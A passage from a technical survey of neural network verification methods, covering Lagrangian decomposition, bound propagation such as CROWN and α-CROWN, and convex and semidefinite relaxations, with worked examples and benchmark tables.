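max over z of [λₖ·h(z) − μₖ·z] + max over a of [(Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁ − λₖ)·a].

With the decomposition, a has to fit z, which leaves a single maximum:

max over z of [(Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁)·h(z) − μₖ·z].

Setting a = h(z) in the two separate maxima shows that their sum is never smaller than the joint maximum. So for the same μ, the decomposition gives a bound at least as tight, whatever λ is. Bunel and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks. Both methods have the same optimal bound, but a verifier approaches it faster with the decomposition. The two methods give the same bound in the small example, because a network with one hidden layer has no λ.

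Bunel and colleagues minimise the new dual either with subgradient steps or with a proximal method, which penalises large changes and lets the program calculate its step sizes. They tested both inside a complete verifier that splits queries into cases, using three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and a one-hour limit per query. The table gives the average time and the share of queries that timed out.

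| How the verifier computed bounds | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs solved by Gurobi | 1,589 s; 10.6% | 2,912 s; 50.7% | 3,007 s; 54.0% |
| Dual of Dvijotham and colleagues | 427 s; 6.5% | 1,049 s; 20.0% | 509 s; 9.6% |
| Decomposition, subgradient steps | 377 s; 5.8% | 920 s; 18.0% | 390 s; 7.2% |
| Decomposition, proximal method | 369 s; 5.8% | 891 s; 18.0% | 385 s; 6.8% |

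Most of the gain came from replacing Gurobi with any of the dual methods. On the base network, Gurobi solved about a quarter as many subproblems as the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, but each took roughly 15 times as long. Hardware accounts for part of this difference, because Gurobi ran on one processor core and solved subproblems one at a time, while the dual methods ran on a graphics processor (GPU) and handled 200 or 300 at once. The dual methods suit GPUs because their main operations are the matrix multiplications and convolutions that the network itself uses. Changing from one dual to the other saved a further 12% to 24%.

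The decomposition still treats the neurons within a layer independently. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) replaces the separate limits on each neuron with zonotopes, regions formed by adding line segments together. Zonotopes preserve some of the dependence between neurons. The subproblems become harder to solve, and each needs its own relaxation, but the bounds can be tighter than the linear program's.

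### Prices that are functions

In all the methods so far, the cost of a mismatch grows in proportion to its size. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, allow the price to be any function of a layer's values. For a network with one hidden layer and a price function p, the bound is

max over z of [c·h(z) − p(z)] + max over x of p(W₁x + b₁) + d.

It is valid for the same reason as before: at values that the network really computes, the two p terms cancel.

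A curved price can do what no single number μ could do in the small example. Take

p(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 0.2(z₁² + z₂²).

Each neuron then contributes |z|/2 − 0.2z², which is at most 0.3125. In terms of the inputs, p equals x₁ + 0.4(x₁² + x₂²), which is at most 1.8. The bound on y is 2 × 0.3125 + 1.8 = 2.425, so the verifier can now return yes for y ≤ 2.5. The squared terms help because they penalize the corner (2, 2), which the network cannot reach. There z₁² + z₂² is 8, while it is at most 4 for any allowed input.

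Berrada and colleagues prove that the best multiplier function always gives the exact worst case. That function is the violation computed by the rest of the network, here c·h(z). With it, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on z vanishes, and the part that depends on x is the original verification problem, so it is no easier to solve. A useful multiplier function must therefore be expressive enough to tighten the bound and simple enough to maximise. Linear functions give the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues. Quadratic functions, with a particular grouping of layers, give the dual of a semidefinite relaxation.

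The framework also covers random inputs and networks with random weights, which was its main purpose. One experiment isolates the effect of the Lagrange multiplier function. The task was to detect images unlike the training data under random noise, and the team computed the area under the curve (AUC), a score of how well a detector separates two groups, that each method could guarantee. A method that used only the limits on the noise guaranteed 5.4%. Linear multipliers raised this to 5.6%, and adding an exponential term at the first layer, which accounts for how rare large noise is, raised it to 23.2%. The exponential version added about 760 seconds to a baseline of 228. Berrada and colleagues warn that their guarantees, like those of earlier methods, depend heavily on the quality of the intermediate bounds.

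### Multipliers in current verifiers

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) still lists linear programming solvers and duality-based methods as the usual ways to solve the relaxed problem. Verifiers also use multipliers for smaller tasks within a larger search. When a verifier splits a query into cases, each case adds an inequality, such as "this neuron is off", which the verifier can use to tighten bounds on other neurons.

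*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) bounds the worst case using one Lagrange multiplier per inequality. Suppose we want the maximum of v·x over the inputs in a box that satisfy g·x ≤ t. For any β ≥ 0, the maximum of v·x − β(g·x − t) over the whole box is an upper bound. This bound is piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where β = vᵢ/gᵢ for some input coordinate i. Sorting these values therefore gives the best β exactly, with no step size to choose. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time and holds the others fixed.

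On a GPU, one round of these updates took 0.0028 seconds. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds to compute bounds of similar accuracy, even when limited to ten iterations. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025.

The separate terms of the dual can also guide the search. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, compare a network's outputs on two nearby inputs. They use each neuron's term in the dual to estimate how much splitting on that neuron would improve the bound. The verifier already computes these terms to bound the query, so the estimates take almost no extra computation.

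## Computing bounds in one backward pass

Wong and Kolter derived their backward network by eliminating multipliers from a dual. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) derives a very similar computation by substitution. Its method, CROWN, starts with the violation at the output and replaces one layer at a time with straight-line bounds until it has an upper bound that is linear in the input. DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) is equivalent. This approach is called bound propagation, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) lists seven current verifiers that use some version of it.

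### Substituting layer by layer

As before, the violation is c·aₙ + d, where aₙ holds the outputs of the last hidden layer. To bound it from above, we need an upper bound on each neuron with a positive coefficient and a lower bound on each neuron with a negative one. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u] and output a, CROWN uses one line on each side:

αz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

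Let λ be the coefficient of a neuron's output. Replacing the output with the right line gives a coefficient μ for the neuron's input:

- if the neuron is always on, μ = λ, and if it is always off, μ = 0;
- if it is unstable and λ is positive, μ = λu/(u − l), and the bound gains the constant −μl;
- if it is unstable and λ is negative, μ = αλ.

Since zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ, the coefficients for the previous layer's outputs are

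λₖ₋₁ = Wₖᵀμₖ,

and the constant grows by μₖ·bₖ. The pass starts with λₙ = c and repeats these two steps until it reaches the input, where the bound reads

violation ≤ (W₁ᵀμ₁)·x + constant.

The last step maximises this linear function over the input set, using the formula for the input term of the Lagrangian dual. For a Euclidean ball, the length of the coefficient vector replaces the sum of absolute values in that formula.

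Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, work through a network with two hidden layers and no biases. Its inputs are x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3, and it computes

a₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂),

a₃ = ReLU(4a₁ − 2a₂), a₄ = ReLU(2a₁ + a₂),

output = −2a₃ + a₄.

To bound the output from above with α = 0, start at the last line. The coefficient of a₃ is negative, so its lower line applies, and with slope 0 the term disappears. The input of a₄ is never negative, so a₄ = 2a₁ + a₂. Both coefficients are now positive. The inputs of a₁ and a₂ lie in [−5, 7] and [−10, 18], so their upper lines have slopes 7/12 and 18/28. Substituting them gives

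output ≤ 0.40x₁ + 3.74x₂ + 12.26,

which is at most 24.29. Interval arithmetic gives 32, and the true maximum is about 18.86. The backward pass does better than intervals because it keeps x₁ and x₂ as variables until the end, so that their contributions through a₁ and a₂ can partly cancel.

Other activation functions need only their own pair of bounding lines, such as tangents and chords for tanh. Zhang and colleagues report that computing bounds took about 20% longer for networks with tanh, sigmoid or arctan than for ReLU networks.

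### The coefficients as dual multipliers

The λ and μ from a backward pass are also valid multipliers for the Lagrangian dual, and they give exactly the same bound there. Because λₖ = Wₖ₊₁ᵀμₖ₊₁, the dual's term for aₖ vanishes. An unstable ReLU contributes the largest of −μl, 0 and (λ − μ)u:

- If λ is positive, then μ = λu/(u − l). Both −μl and (λ − μ)u equal −λul/(u − l), which is the constant that the backward pass adds.
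- If λ is negative, then μ = αλ. Neither −μl nor (λ − μ)u is above zero, so the neuron contributes nothing, and the backward pass adds nothing either.

Stable neurons contribute nothing to either calculation, and the input and bias terms are identical. Each backward pass therefore evaluates the dual at one choice of multipliers. Weak duality gives a second proof that the result is an upper bound, and it implies that no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the best dual bound for the same intermediate bounds.

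Salman and colleagues describe the two derivations as greedy ways of solving the same relaxed problem, one working with the network's values and the other with multipliers. This connection is useful for designing new methods. For example, *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) adds extra constraints to the linear program, takes the dual, and derives from it a backward pass that accounts for those constraints.

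### What a pass costs

The backward pass that computes a bound multiplies by each weight matrix once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes about as long as the backward pass that computes a gradient. Bounding several outputs takes one pass per output.

Most of the computation goes into the intermediate bounds, since a pass needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw any lines. CROWN treats each hidden neuron as if it were the output and runs a pass from there back to the input, starting with the first layer. For a network with m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues report that this takes on the order of m²n³ operations in total. Running the network on one input takes about mn², so the full calculation takes roughly as many operations as running the network once for every neuron it contains.

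Xu, Shi and colleagues describe two combinations that take less computation. The first computes the intermediate bounds with interval arithmetic and runs a backward pass only from the output, which is fast but gives looser bounds. The second carries linear bounds forward from the input. Its computation grows with the number of inputs instead of the number of neurons, so it suits networks with few inputs.

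Even the full calculation is much faster than linear programming. Zhang and colleagues certified a distance for CIFAR-10 images on a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute per image, using one processor core. Salman and colleagues estimated that linear programs would take more than a day per image on a network of that size.

### Choosing the slope

The upper line of an unstable ReLU is fixed, but the slope of the lower line is free. Fast-Lin, a method that preceded CROWN, makes the two lines parallel by setting α = u/(u − l), the same choice as Wong and Kolter's. CROWN instead picks the slope that leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the graph of ReLU. That area is

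αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2,

which is smallest at one end of the range: α = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and α = 0 if it is smaller. In a tie, Zhang and colleagues use α = 1. On two large networks, this rule increased the distances they could certify by 19% to 26% over Fast-Lin, for roughly twice the computing time.

The smallest area doesn't always give the best bound. In the running example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both coefficients are positive, so the pass never uses a lower line and the bound is 3 whatever the slopes. Changing one sign makes the slope matter:

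y′ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

With x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1 as before, the true maximum is 2, which the network reaches at (1, 1). The upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second give

y′ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 − α(x₁ − x₂) = (½ − α)x₁ + (½ + α)x₂ + 1.

The maximum over the inputs is |½ − α| + ½ + α + 1, which equals 3 at α = 1 and 2 at α = 0. The bound of 2 is exact. Both neurons have inputs in [−2, 2], so the two slopes give relaxations of equal area, and CROWN's tie-break rule selects α = 1, which gives the looser bound.

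### Tuning the slopes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treat the slopes as variables to optimise. Their method is now known as α-CROWN. If U(x, α) is the linear upper bound that a backward pass produces with slopes α, the method looks for

the minimum over α of the maximum over x of U(x, α),

with every slope between 0 and 1. The maximum over x has a formula, and the same software that computes gradients for training can compute how the bound changes with each slope. The method takes a gradient step, moves any slope that has left the range back to its nearest end, and runs the pass again.

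For y′, the bound is 2α + 1 when α is above ½, so its derivative there is 2. Starting from α = 1, gradient steps of size 0.1 lower the slope α to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the bound falls from 3 to 2.6, 2.2 and 2. A verifier checking whether y′ ≤ 2.5 would return "unknown" after the first pass and "yes" after two steps. Because the problem is not convex in α, gradient steps may not find the best slopes in a deeper network, but the bound is valid at every step.

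If the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. α-CROWN can find a tighter bound because it also computes the intermediate bounds with backward passes, and these bounds depend on slopes in earlier layers. Tuning those slopes tightens the intermediate bounds, which shrinks the triangles. A linear program has to fix its triangles in advance, because treating the intermediate bounds l and u as variables would make it nonlinear.

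In an example from Xu, Zhang and colleagues, a linear program gave a much tighter bound than a backward pass with slopes set by a simple rule, but tuning the slopes with α-CROWN soon produced a better bound than the linear program's. A new linear program built from the tuned intermediate bounds gave a bound only slightly tighter than α-CROWN's.

Each intermediate bound can also have slopes of its own. Take one input x between −1 and 1, with a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(x + 1). The neuron that computes a₂ is always on. Suppose that one neuron in the next layer receives −a₁ and another receives a₂ − a₁. With slope α for a₁, the upper limits on these inputs are

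−a₁ ≤ α and a₂ − a₁ ≤ 2 − α.

The true maxima are 0 and 1, so one limit is exact at α = 0 and the other at α = 1. A shared slope of ½ would give limits of 0.5 and 1.5. Separate slopes make both limits exact and also show that the neuron receiving −a₁ is always off, so it needs no triangle. They take more memory and computing time, because the number of slopes can grow with the number of pairs of neurons in different layers. Ladner and colleagues note that the verifier α,β-CROWN tunes its intermediate and final bounds together.

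### Speed against linear programming

Like the other dual methods, backward passes consist mainly of matrix multiplications and convolutions, so a GPU can process many neurons or input sets in one batch. Xu, Zhang and colleagues estimate that tuning the slopes on a GPU can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

They tested the method inside a complete verifier, using the same three CIFAR-10 architectures and one-hour limit as Bunel and colleagues. The table gives average times in seconds. "Easy" queries are those that the verifier based on linear programs solved within 800 seconds, and "hard" queries are those that took it more than 2,400 seconds.

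| How the verifier computed bounds | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Untuned slopes, many cases at once | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Tuned slopes, one case at a time | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Tuned slopes, many cases at once | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

With untuned slopes, the fast passes gave bounds so loose that the verifier was slightly slower than with linear programs, even though it handled many cases at once. Tuning the slopes made it 2 to 10 times faster than with linear programs, and batching made it another 2 to 8 times faster. The GPU accounts for only part of the gain, since α-CROWN was still much faster than the linear programs on a single processor core.

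The advantage over other dual methods was smaller. The Lagrangian decomposition of Bunel and colleagues, also run on a GPU, averaged 511 seconds on the wide network and 230 seconds on the deep one. On the hard queries for the base network, it was about as fast as α-CROWN.

### General computation graphs

Early programs for bound propagation each handled one type of network, and each new architecture required a new derivation by hand. Xu, Shi and colleagues made these hand derivations unnecessary with auto_LiRPA, a library that works on any computation graph built from operations it supports. A computation graph represents a function as simple operations, such as additions, matrix multiplications and ReLUs, connected by arrows that show which results each operation uses.

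Each type of operation has a rule that takes the coefficients of its result and returns coefficients for its inputs, plus a constant. The library applies these rules backwards from the output. If several later operations use the same result, it adds up the coefficients from all of them before going further back. In a residual network, for example, a value v may both pass through a ReLU and skip it, giving v + ReLU(v). If the ReLU is unstable and its upper line has slope 0.5, v receives a coefficient of 1 from the skip connection and 0.5 from the ReLU, for a total of 1.5.

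Multiplying two variables requires planes instead of lines. If p is at most u and q is at least l, then (u − p)(q − l) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

pq ≤ lp + uq − ul.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q, so the backward pass can continue through it. Rules like this let the library handle Transformers, which multiply computed values together. Li and colleagues also list division, exponentials and trigonometric functions as supported operations, so a verifier can bound a neural controller together with the equations of the machine it controls.

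The input set can vary too, as long as the program can maximise a linear function over it. Xu, Shi and colleagues bounded the outputs of text classifiers when an attacker may replace up to six words with synonyms. They computed the maximum by going through the sentence word by word and recording the largest value for each number of replacements. The library can also treat the network's weights as inputs and bound how much the output changes when they change.

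The same library can train networks to have tight bounds. Bounding every class score separately takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of classes, so Xu, Shi and colleagues treated the training loss as the output to bound, which needs only one backward pass. Training with these bounds took roughly three to five times as long as ordinary training.

### A faster implementation

auto_LiRPA is written in Python, which makes it awkward to call from verifiers in other languages. Luna, by LeCates and Wu, is the first C++ implementation of α-CROWN. It uses interval arithmetic to find stable neurons and then runs backward passes to tighten the limits on unstable ones.

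LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of queries from VNN-COMP 2025, with 20 tuning steps each, 40 processor cores and a limit of 300 seconds. Luna was faster on all 11 sets, and the bounds were usually about equally tight. On the CIFAR-100 networks, Luna averaged 45 seconds and finished 170 of 200 queries, while auto_LiRPA averaged 137 seconds and finished 100. The output intervals on those networks had an average width of 4.63 for Luna and 4.62 for auto_LiRPA.

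On the smallest problems, much of the difference is probably start-up time, since auto_LiRPA averaged more than five seconds on every set while Luna sometimes needed only half a second. The machines had no GPUs, so the comparison does not show which program is faster on the hardware that verifiers such as α,β-CROWN normally use. So far Luna only computes bounds, and LeCates and Wu leave its integration into a complete verifier to future work.

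## Limits of neuron-by-neuron relaxation and ways to tighten it

The relaxation limits how tight the bounds can be, however fast the bound propagation program runs. In the small example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the triangle linear program, its Lagrangian dual and the backward pass all give an upper bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2. Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

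### The convex relaxation barrier

The barrier applies to every method that keeps the equations between layers and replaces each activation function separately with a convex region, using only limits on that function's own input. These methods include Ehlers's linear program, the duals by Dvijotham et al. and by Wong and Kolter, and bound propagation methods such as CROWN. Given the same intermediate bounds, none of them can produce a tighter upper bound than the program that uses the smallest convex region for each neuron, which for ReLU is the triangle.

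A better solver only gets closer to the maximum of the neuron-by-neuron linear program, and the dual's best bound equals that maximum. Even α-CROWN, which also tunes the intermediate bounds, cannot give a tighter bound than a linear program whose intermediate bounds all come from linear programming too.

Salman and colleagues used their cluster to compute this best possible neuron-by-neuron bound. On MNIST, they bounded the share of test images that have an adversarial example within a given distance. They compared the result with an attack and with an exact solver, which represents each unstable ReLU by an on-off variable and was limited to an hour per problem. The table shows results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Its last three columns are upper bounds on the share of images with such an adversarial example.

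| Training method and largest change per pixel | Failures found by the attack | Exact solver | Best neuron-by-neuron bound | Wong and Kolter's fast dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To minimise the fast dual's bound, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

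A weak attack could also contribute to the gap between an attack and a bound, but results from the exact solver show that it doesn't explain the whole gap. For the network trained on adversarial examples, the solver proved that at most 34.37% of images can fail, so at least 27 percentage points of the 61.59% bound come from the relaxation. The gap is much smaller in the last row, so Salman and colleagues note that the barrier may matter less for networks trained with verification in mind.

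### The missing joint constraint

The small example shows where the looseness comes from. Its hidden inputs, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, always satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. Since ReLU(z) is never larger than |z|, the outputs satisfy

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.

Adding this one inequality to the linear program gives the exact answer.

The linear program's solution puts both neurons at (z, a) = (1, 1.5). This point is an average of two points on the graph of ReLU, so every convex region that contains the graph also contains it. Any convex relaxation that treats the two neurons separately therefore allows y = 3.

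### Using a neuron's separate inputs

A relaxation can still treat one neuron at a time and pass the barrier, provided it uses the separate inputs to the neuron instead of only their weighted sum z. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derived the smallest convex region for a ReLU neuron whose inputs vary within a box. For the two neurons in the example, the new upper limits are

a₁ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂,

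a₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

The upper side of the first neuron's triangle, a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is the average of the two limits in the first line. Using those limits separately gives a tighter bound. Adding a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ to a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives y ≤ 2, which is exact.

A neuron with two inputs needs at most two such inequalities, but one with ten inputs can need 1,260, and the maximum grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all by using an algorithm that takes a solution of the relaxed problem and finds the inequality it violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs. In the example, the linear program's solution has x₂ = 0 and a₁ = 1.5, so it violates a₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

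Two verifiers use this algorithm. The slower one solves the triangle linear program, then runs three rounds of adding the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron and solving again. The faster one runs a backward pass, reconstructs the values of the hidden neurons, replaces a neuron's upper line with a violated inequality, and runs the pass again.

The region is the smallest possible only when the inputs can vary independently within their box. In deeper layers, the inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons, which depend on each other, so some of the gap remains.

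### Constraints on groups of neurons

Another approach is to draw one convex region around the inputs and outputs of several neurons in the same layer. In 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced kPoly, which does this for small groups of neurons. In 2022, Müller and colleagues introduced PRIMA, which approximates the regions to reduce the computation needed.

Grouping neurons doesn't tighten the relaxation if the only information about their inputs is a separate interval for each. The smallest convex region for the pair is then the two triangles combined. A verifier also needs limits on combinations of the inputs. In the example, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ and z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, so both lie between −2 and 2. These limits describe the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. The axes cut it into four triangles, and both ReLUs are linear on each. The triangles' corners are (0, 0), (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), and a₁ + a₂ is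 0 or 2 at each corner. The convex region built from these corners therefore satisfies a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2.

A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and the regions become more complicated as the groups get larger.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared their verifiers with published results for kPoly on the first 1,000 test images, excluding any that the network misclassified. The table gives the number of images verified, with the average time per image in brackets.

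| Method | MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| Triangle linear programs | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 373 (38 s) |
| Separate inputs, backward pass | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Separate inputs, linear programs | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 398 (105 s) |
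| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 399 |
| Images on which an attack failed | 842 | 911 | 746 | 482 |

The backward pass with the new inequalities verified more images than the triangle linear programs on these four networks and took less time. kPoly and the stronger linear programs performed similarly overall. kPoly's reported average times ranged from 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image, on different hardware. On the MNIST networks, even the best method verified little more than half of the images on which the attack failed.

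Shmuel and Katz reduce the computation by using joint constraints for only a few neurons and ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest. They choose these few neurons using the rules verifiers already have for deciding which neuron to split on, because those rules pick out neurons whose separate bounds are too loose. They added this partial multi-neuron relaxation to the verifier Marabou and tested it on fully connected MNIST networks. With it, Marabou solved 49% more queries and took 17% less time than without it. This result compares bounding methods within Marabou, so it does not show how the approach ranks against other verifiers.

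### Cutting planes in the dual

Bound propagation can handle joint constraints without a linear programming solver. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* introduces GCP-CROWN, which adds each extra inequality, or cut, to the backward pass with a multiplier β ≥ 0.

For the cut a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 in the example, this gives

y ≤ a₁ + a₂ − β(a₁ + a₂ − 2) = (1 − β)(a₁ + a₂) + 2β.

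The subtracted term is never positive for a real run of the network, so the inequality holds for any β ≥ 0. For β ≤ 1, the backward pass replaces a₁ + a₂ with its old limit of 3, which gives a bound of 3 − β. Gradient steps can then raise β from 0 to 1 and lower the bound from 3 to 2. Setting β = ½ is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

A cut can involve neurons in different layers and their values before and after ReLU. Cuts add little work to each pass, but the verifier first has to find useful ones. GCP-CROWN takes them from a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Shmuel and Katz warn that this step may not scale to larger networks. Chiu and colleagues left GCP-CROWN out of their experiments with Euclidean balls as input sets because it could not generate proper cuts for them. Later methods learn cuts from the cases that a verifier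 has already split.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations work with products of neuron values. A ReLU's output a equals either 0 or z, so it satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0.

In 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used these conditions in a method that, unlike their earlier one, also covers networks with several hidden layers. It replaces each product of two values with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. The entries need not equal the true products, but the matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that the value computed from its entries for the square of any weighted sum of the original values cannot be negative.

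In the small example, we can rewrite a(a − z) = 0 as (a − z/2)² = z²/4. Adding the equations for the two neurons gives

(a₁ − z₁/2)² + (a₂ − z₂/2)² = (z₁² + z₂²)/4 = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 ≤ 1.

If the squares of two numbers add up to at most 1, the numbers themselves add up to at most √2. Therefore

a₁ + a₂ ≤ √2 + (z₁ + z₂)/2 = √2 + x₁ ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

This is the best bound the semidefinite relaxation can give here, and it proves y ≤ 2.5. The quadratic price function of Berrada and colleagues gave a slightly looser bound of 2.425. Lowering its coefficient from 0.2 to about 0.177 gives the same 2.414 as the semidefinite relaxation, as expected from the link between quadratic prices and semidefinite duals.

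Salman and colleagues point out that the triangle relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite relaxation when a layer has only one neuron.

The main obstacle to semidefinite relaxation is the amount of computation it requires. The number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, and each step of a standard interior-point solver takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's width. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues reduced the memory needed by taking first-order steps on the dual, which follow gradients instead of solving for the whole matrix. Chiu and colleagues still describe semidefinite methods as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation beyond about 10,000 neurons, even with better solvers and hardware. A semidefinite relaxation of a deep network also needs tight intermediate bounds to work well, but computing them the same way is impractical for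 the same reason.

### Doubly non-negative relaxations

The semidefinite solution in the example sets the entry for (a₁ − z₁)(a₂ − z₂) to about −0.21, which is impossible in a real network because neither factor can be negative. A doubly non-negative relaxation splits each value into non-negative parts, such as a and a − z, and requires every entry of their matrix to be zero or more. This constraint excludes the solution above and lowers the bound below 2.414.

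Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, tested this relaxation on small networks with random weights. To avoid solving for the whole matrix, they wrote it as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, so the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

The factored problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local maximum. The value there can lie below the true worst case, which would make it an unsound bound. The method therefore looks for dual multipliers that prove the solution is the global maximum of the relaxation. The non-negativity constraints allow many sets of multipliers at the same solution, and the solver may return a set that doesn't give a proof even when another set would.

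On networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the method found the exact worst case in 95% of queries, and the certificate confirmed each of these solutions. When Zhang, Papalia and colleagues varied width and depth, the relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances, and the factored solver found its optimum in 84% to 100% of queries, depending on the architecture.

These results do not yet give a scalable verifier. The search for multipliers was a semidefinite program of the same size as the original relaxation, and it sometimes ran out of time. In a separate timing test, the direct solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. It is still unknown whether the relaxation stays this tight on larger, trained networks.

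### Affine-image propagation

Chiu and colleagues bring some of the precision of semidefinite relaxations to bound propagation when the input set is a Euclidean ball. They build on SDP-CROWN, a 2025 method that bounds the inputs to each ReLU layer with both intervals and an axis-aligned ellipsoid.

An axis-aligned ellipsoid can be a poor fit for the values that neurons can jointly receive. Suppose two neurons receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 0.9x₂, where (x₁, x₂) lies in a disc. Their possible input pairs form a long, thin ellipse along the diagonal. Any axis-aligned ellipse or box that contains it also contains many pairs the network cannot produce.

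Affine-image propagation keeps the tilted shape by describing the values as z = Wx + b, where x lies in an ellipsoid around the previous layer's values. This description is exact for the first layer if the input set is a ball. In later layers, the only error in the shape comes from enclosing the previous layer's values in an ellipsoid.

The verifier then needs a linear bound on the ReLUs that holds over this shape. Proving the bound exactly would require a large semidefinite constraint at every step. Chiu and colleagues replace this constraint with the simpler condition that, after a rescaling that the method tunes, each diagonal entry of a matrix is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Every matrix that meets this condition is positive semidefinite, but some positive semidefinite matrices fail it, so the bound is sound but may be looser than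 necessary. The method also tunes the slopes of the linear bounds freely, whereas SDP-CROWN takes them from α-CROWN's family of lines.

The largest gains came on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without limiting how quickly their outputs can change. Without case splitting, affine-image propagation verified between 17 and 57.5 percentage points more images than the best earlier method on each network. On an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, α-CROWN verified 0% of images, SDP-CROWN 33% and affine-image propagation 90.5%, while an attack failed on 98.5%. On a similarly trained CIFAR-10 network, the three methods verified 0.5%, 9% and 39.5%, and the attack failed on 63.5%.

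The new method took about 4 to 25 seconds per image on the five networks, while SDP-CROWN took 7 to 8 seconds. For these networks, Chiu and colleagues applied the tilted shape only at the first layer. The gain over SDP-CROWN was 2 to 11.5 points on networks trained to limit how quickly their outputs can change, where the upright ellipsoid was already a good fit. All of these experiments used Euclidean balls, so they did not measure how much the method helps when each pixel has its own limit.

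### What relaxations can express exactly

Different networks can compute the same function, and some are easier to bound than others, so choosing the right network might avoid the barrier. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which functions have at least one finite ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly on every input box.

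Every piecewise linear function of one variable that is convex or never decreases can be computed by a finite ReLU network for which the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every interval. But no finite ReLU network that computes the two-variable function max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box.

The proof first zooms in on a point where x = y, choosing a region so small that every ReLU either stays on one side of zero or switches exactly on the line x = y. On that region, a simpler network can replace the original without loosening the triangle bounds:

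max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

Once the region is rescaled to the unit square, the input x − y to this ReLU lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound on max(x, y) is then (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the true value is 1.

The theorem concerns exact bounds. An earlier result, which Baader and colleagues cite, shows that a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region in such a way that even interval arithmetic gives bounds accurate to within any chosen error. Such a network may be hard to find by training.

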